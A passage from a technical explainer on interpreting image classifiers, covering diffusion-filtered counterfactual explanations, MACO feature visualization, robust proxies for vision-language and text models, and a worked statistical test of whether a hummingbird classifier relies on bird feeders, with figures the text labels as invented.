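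*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* filters the deployed classifier's gradient instead of using a robust classifier. The filter uses a diffusion model that can generate images of a requested class. The difference between the diffusion model's predictions with and without the request gives a direction towards that class. For each patch of the compressed image, the method compares this direction with the deployed classifier's gradient and sets the patch's gradient to zero if the angle between them is too large.

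All the class-related push that remains thus comes from the deployed classifier, so the result is easier to attribute to that classifier than a cone-projected edit is. But the filter hides disagreements between the classifier and the diffusion model. If a classifier relies on a hospital's stamp that the diffusion model does not associate with the disease, the filter is likely to delete the evidence of that reliance. A hummingbird feeder will probably pass the filter, because a diffusion model trained on many photographs of hummingbirds is likely to associate them with feeders.

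Feature visualization can also work on a standard network without changing it. In 2023, Fel and colleagues introduced MACO, short for magnitude-constrained optimisation. It treats a picture as a sum of waves, each with a *magnitude*, which gives its strength, and a *phase*, which gives its position. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

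$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big),\qquad \varphi^*=\arg\max_\varphi\, R\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)_j.$$

Here $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the waves back into a picture, and $R(x)_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the deployed model. The fixed magnitudes prevent the search from filling the picture with strong high-frequency static.

MACO constrains the generated image without changing the model being explained. Engstrom and colleagues objected to earlier constraints of this kind because nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the network, and the same objection applies to MACO. Running MACO on a network with random weights gives a rough idea of what the constraint produces by itself. The general limits of feature visualization still apply, but a feeder in a MACO image at least suggests a hypothesis about the engineer's own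 classifier.

### Vision-language models and text

Nearly all robust proxies are image classifiers. Hosseini and colleagues tested cues from a robust ResNet on vision-language models, but those models were being tested, not used as proxies. Zaher and colleagues leave to future work any application to language and robust versions of encoders such as CLIP, which maps images and captions into a shared space.

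*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann et al., 2024) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that its output for a perturbed picture stays close to the original encoder's output for the clean picture. The goal was to defend vision-language models against attack, but the resulting encoder could also serve as a proxy for the original. It would have an advantage over a robust ResNet because it is trained to match the outputs of the model being explained. Using it as a proxy seems to be largely untried.

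For text models, it isn't clear what would count as a robust proxy. A picture can change by two brightness steps without anyone noticing, but replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers can instead make small changes to the numerical vectors that represent the words, but the changed vectors usually don't correspond to any readable text.

### A worked test of the bird feeder

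Testing a behaviour claim requires none of these methods. The engineer can run her own classifier on photographs, using the proxy only to decide what to photograph. The results in this example are invented.

She first writes down the claim she will test, including the smallest effect that would matter to her. For example, she might claim that adding a feeder to a garden with no hummingbird raises the share of pictures her classifier labels "hummingbird" by at least 10 percentage points. Deciding this in advance keeps her from switching to red flowers if the feeders turn out to be harmless. If she tested, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, all 322 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found, about 16 would look harmful even if none were. She should therefore repeat any positive result from such a search on new photographs.

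She collects 200 photographs of feeders with no hummingbird, from her customers' cameras if she can, and otherwise through a text search. She should not use the proxy or her classifier to choose them, to avoid the selection bias that affects the scores on Spurious ImageNet. Two people check every photograph, and she keeps it only if both see a feeder and neither sees a hummingbird.

The best control for each photograph is a second one taken from the same spot with the feeder removed. If she can't arrange that, she looks for a similar garden in similar light. A third photograph, with a red lantern of the same size in place of the feeder, tests whether any red object would have the same effect.

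Suppose her classifier answers "hummingbird" for 62 of the 200 feeders, 8 of the empty gardens and 22 of the lanterns. The feeder raises the rate by 27 points and the lantern by 7, so redness explains some of the effect but not most of it. To see how precise the 27 points are, she counts the pairs in which the answer differs. If 56 pairs have "hummingbird" only with the feeder and 2 only without it, the standard error is

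$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{56+2-\frac{(56-2)^2}{200}}\approx0.033,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 34 points. Even the lower end is well above the 10 points that she decided would matter.

She also paints the feeder out of the first set of photographs and into the second, because photographs from the same spot can still differ in light or wind, and photographs of different gardens differ in many other ways. Editing leaves traces that may affect the classifier, so she repaints an equally large patch of leaves in another copy of each picture and subtracts the effect of that edit from the effect of the feeder edit.

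A generator can help with insertion. Neuhaus and colleagues adapted the diffusion method to increase a chosen spurious component. When it added graffiti to photographs, the robust network classified them as "freight car", and when it added a flag, as "flagpole", although neither object was there. Their version also has a term that pushes the picture towards the class itself. The engineer should leave this term out because it may add parts of a hummingbird along with the feeder.

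She should make the same edits to photographs that do contain hummingbirds. A classifier may label an empty feeder "hummingbird" and still recognise every hummingbird photographed without a feeder. In that case the feeder causes false alarms but no misses, and she needs more pictures of empty feeders rather than of hummingbirds in the wild.

For each comparison, she records two effect sizes. The first is the change in how often the classifier answers "hummingbird". The second is the change in the margin between the "hummingbird" score and the highest other score, which reveals shifts too small to change the label. The "quill" result on Spurious ImageNet showed that an AUC alone would not be enough. If her product hides answers below a certain confidence, she should apply the same threshold here, since only the answers that customers see can mislead them.

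She reports a negative result the same way. If the classifier labels none of the 200 feeders "hummingbird", the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. For a product that processes images of 1,000 empty feeders a day, that could mean up to about 15 false hummingbird labels daily.
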